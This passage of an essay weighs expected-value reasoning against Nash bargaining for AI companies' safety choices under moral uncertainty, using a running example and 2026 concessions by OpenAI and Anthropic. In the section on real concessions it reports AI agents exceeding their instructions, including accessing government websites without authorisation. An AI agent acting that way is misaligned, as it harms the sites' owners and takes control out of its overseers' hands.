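Critics call MEC fanatical because a theory with a tiny credence can determine a decision if it assigns high enough stakes. A critic could call the parliament fanatical too. At a credence of 0.02, the non-endangerment delegate wins testing for certain, and its share of the available safety is 15 times its credence.

The bargaining theorist's best reply is that the commercial delegate loses only 2% of its stake when the company tests. Under both the anti-utopia point and the wider agenda, the non-endangerment delegate's share of that stake never exceeds its credence. MEC has no such limit. At a credence of 0.01, it would stop the company from training its next model if one point of risk were worth more than 264 points of cost. In the bargain, the same credence gives the delegate only a 50% chance of testing. Kaczmarek and colleagues go further, saying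 that their version of bargaining dissolves the problem of fanaticism.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are more cautious, considering the Nash approach "somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than MEC" but not immune, because an improbable theory can win outright when deadlock would be ruinous for the other side. The reply also depends on lotteries. If the company refuses to leave its safety policy to chance, it can consider only definite packages. Doing nothing gives the non-endangerment delegate a gain of zero, which makes the Nash product zero. Any package that gives both delegates some gain therefore beats doing nothing, even if the credence in non-endangerment is one in a million. The company would then have to adopt testing, and if the cheapest measure on its list had cost half the commercial delegate's stake, it would have had to adopt that. Leaders who dislike randomising should therefore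 calculate the bargain with lotteries and then round the result to a definite package.

The drawback of this resistance to fanaticism is that the formula ignores the absolute size of the risk. The company adopts testing and the delay whether the avoidable risk of catastrophe is 2% or 1 in 10 million, because the measures remove half of it in both cases. In the first case, the company leaves the public exposed to an avoidable 1% chance of catastrophe, even though its leaders think there is a one in five chance that avoiding such exposure is their foremost duty. Many people would call that reckless and want the stakes to count for more.

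Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether fanaticism is a fault, partly because it seems reasonable for someone who is nearly certain of consequentialism to refuse to kill one person for a slightly greater good, given that killing is very seriously wrong according to the theories that forbid it. They also cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any decision theory that avoids fanaticism is objectionably timid. Under such a theory, one should sometimes reject a very slightly lower chance of a larger reward, however much larger it is.

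More generally, defenders of MEC argue that expected utility theory is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, so anyone who wants to treat moral uncertainty differently must justify doing so. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that the analogy is weakest where MEC most depends on it, in comparing values. A gambler can measure every outcome at a casino table in dollars, but there may be no common unit for the values of two moral theories. They see this as a reason to take alternatives seriously, not as fatal to MEC.

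In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leaned towards MEC and thought fanaticism was the most plausible ground for resisting that conclusion. Besides the problem of small worlds, they objected to bargaining because the Nash formula avoids the wrong kind of moral risk. In their example, there are two equally probable theories and two equally probable states of the world. Option A is worth 2 to the first theory and 1 to the second in one state, and the reverse in the other. Option B is worth 2 to the first theory and 1 to the second in both states. With a disagreement point of zero, the Nash formula selects A because its expected value is 1.5 for each theory. But whichever state occurs, one theory gets 2 and the other gets 1, so A is no more of a compromise than B. MEC ranks the two options equally if the theories share a scale.

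The published version is milder and leaves open which method is better, since MEC can match many of bargaining's attractions if it rescales the theories suitably. The company's results fit that verdict fairly well. At a credence of 0.2, the two methods can recommend the same package, and the strongest reason to prefer bargaining is how MEC behaves when someone insists that safety has infinite weight.

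### What real concessions cost

The numbers in the running example are invented, but two AI companies made some comparable concessions in the autumn of 2026. These cases illustrate what companies give up by taking such measures, but they do not show that either company reasons by bargaining between moral theories.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company paused training of its most advanced models from September 20 to October 1 and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company had disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent in completing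 tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

Customers pay for persistence, so in this case the commercial delegate would give up part of what makes the product valuable. But the delegate might have wanted the pause anyway. A company whose agents break into government websites risks losing customers and being sued, and a measure that protects it from both may cost it nothing overall.

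Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that it acted without any such incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The latest example is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the time is mainly for improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

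The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated part of the benefit of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The estimate only measures how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, the delay could remove a good deal of risk even if it didn't postpone those capabilities.

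The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic continued these waits while AI progress accelerated, they would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a model from the same group to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. These figures assume that the company repeats the wait for every new model, so they can't be compared directly with the effect of a single delay. Still, they suggest that real safety measures differ greatly in how much they achieve for each week they take, and such differences let a delegate with a low credence win so much.

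The commercial cost is just as hard to measure. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. If investors welcomed the delay, it could even benefit the commercial delegate, and the company would not need a bargain to justify it. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and Amodei announced the delay together with proposals for laws that would also bind his competitors. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was a sacrifice at all, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using its computers for later training stages.

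Replacing the invented numbers with estimates like these could change the bargain a lot. Suppose the short delay in the running example still loses 6 points but removes only 4 points of risk instead of 20. With a credence of 0.2, the delegates would drop the delay and agree on testing with a 43% chance of stronger security. The loss would fall only from 8 points to 7.2, but the reduction in risk would fall from 50 points to about 39.
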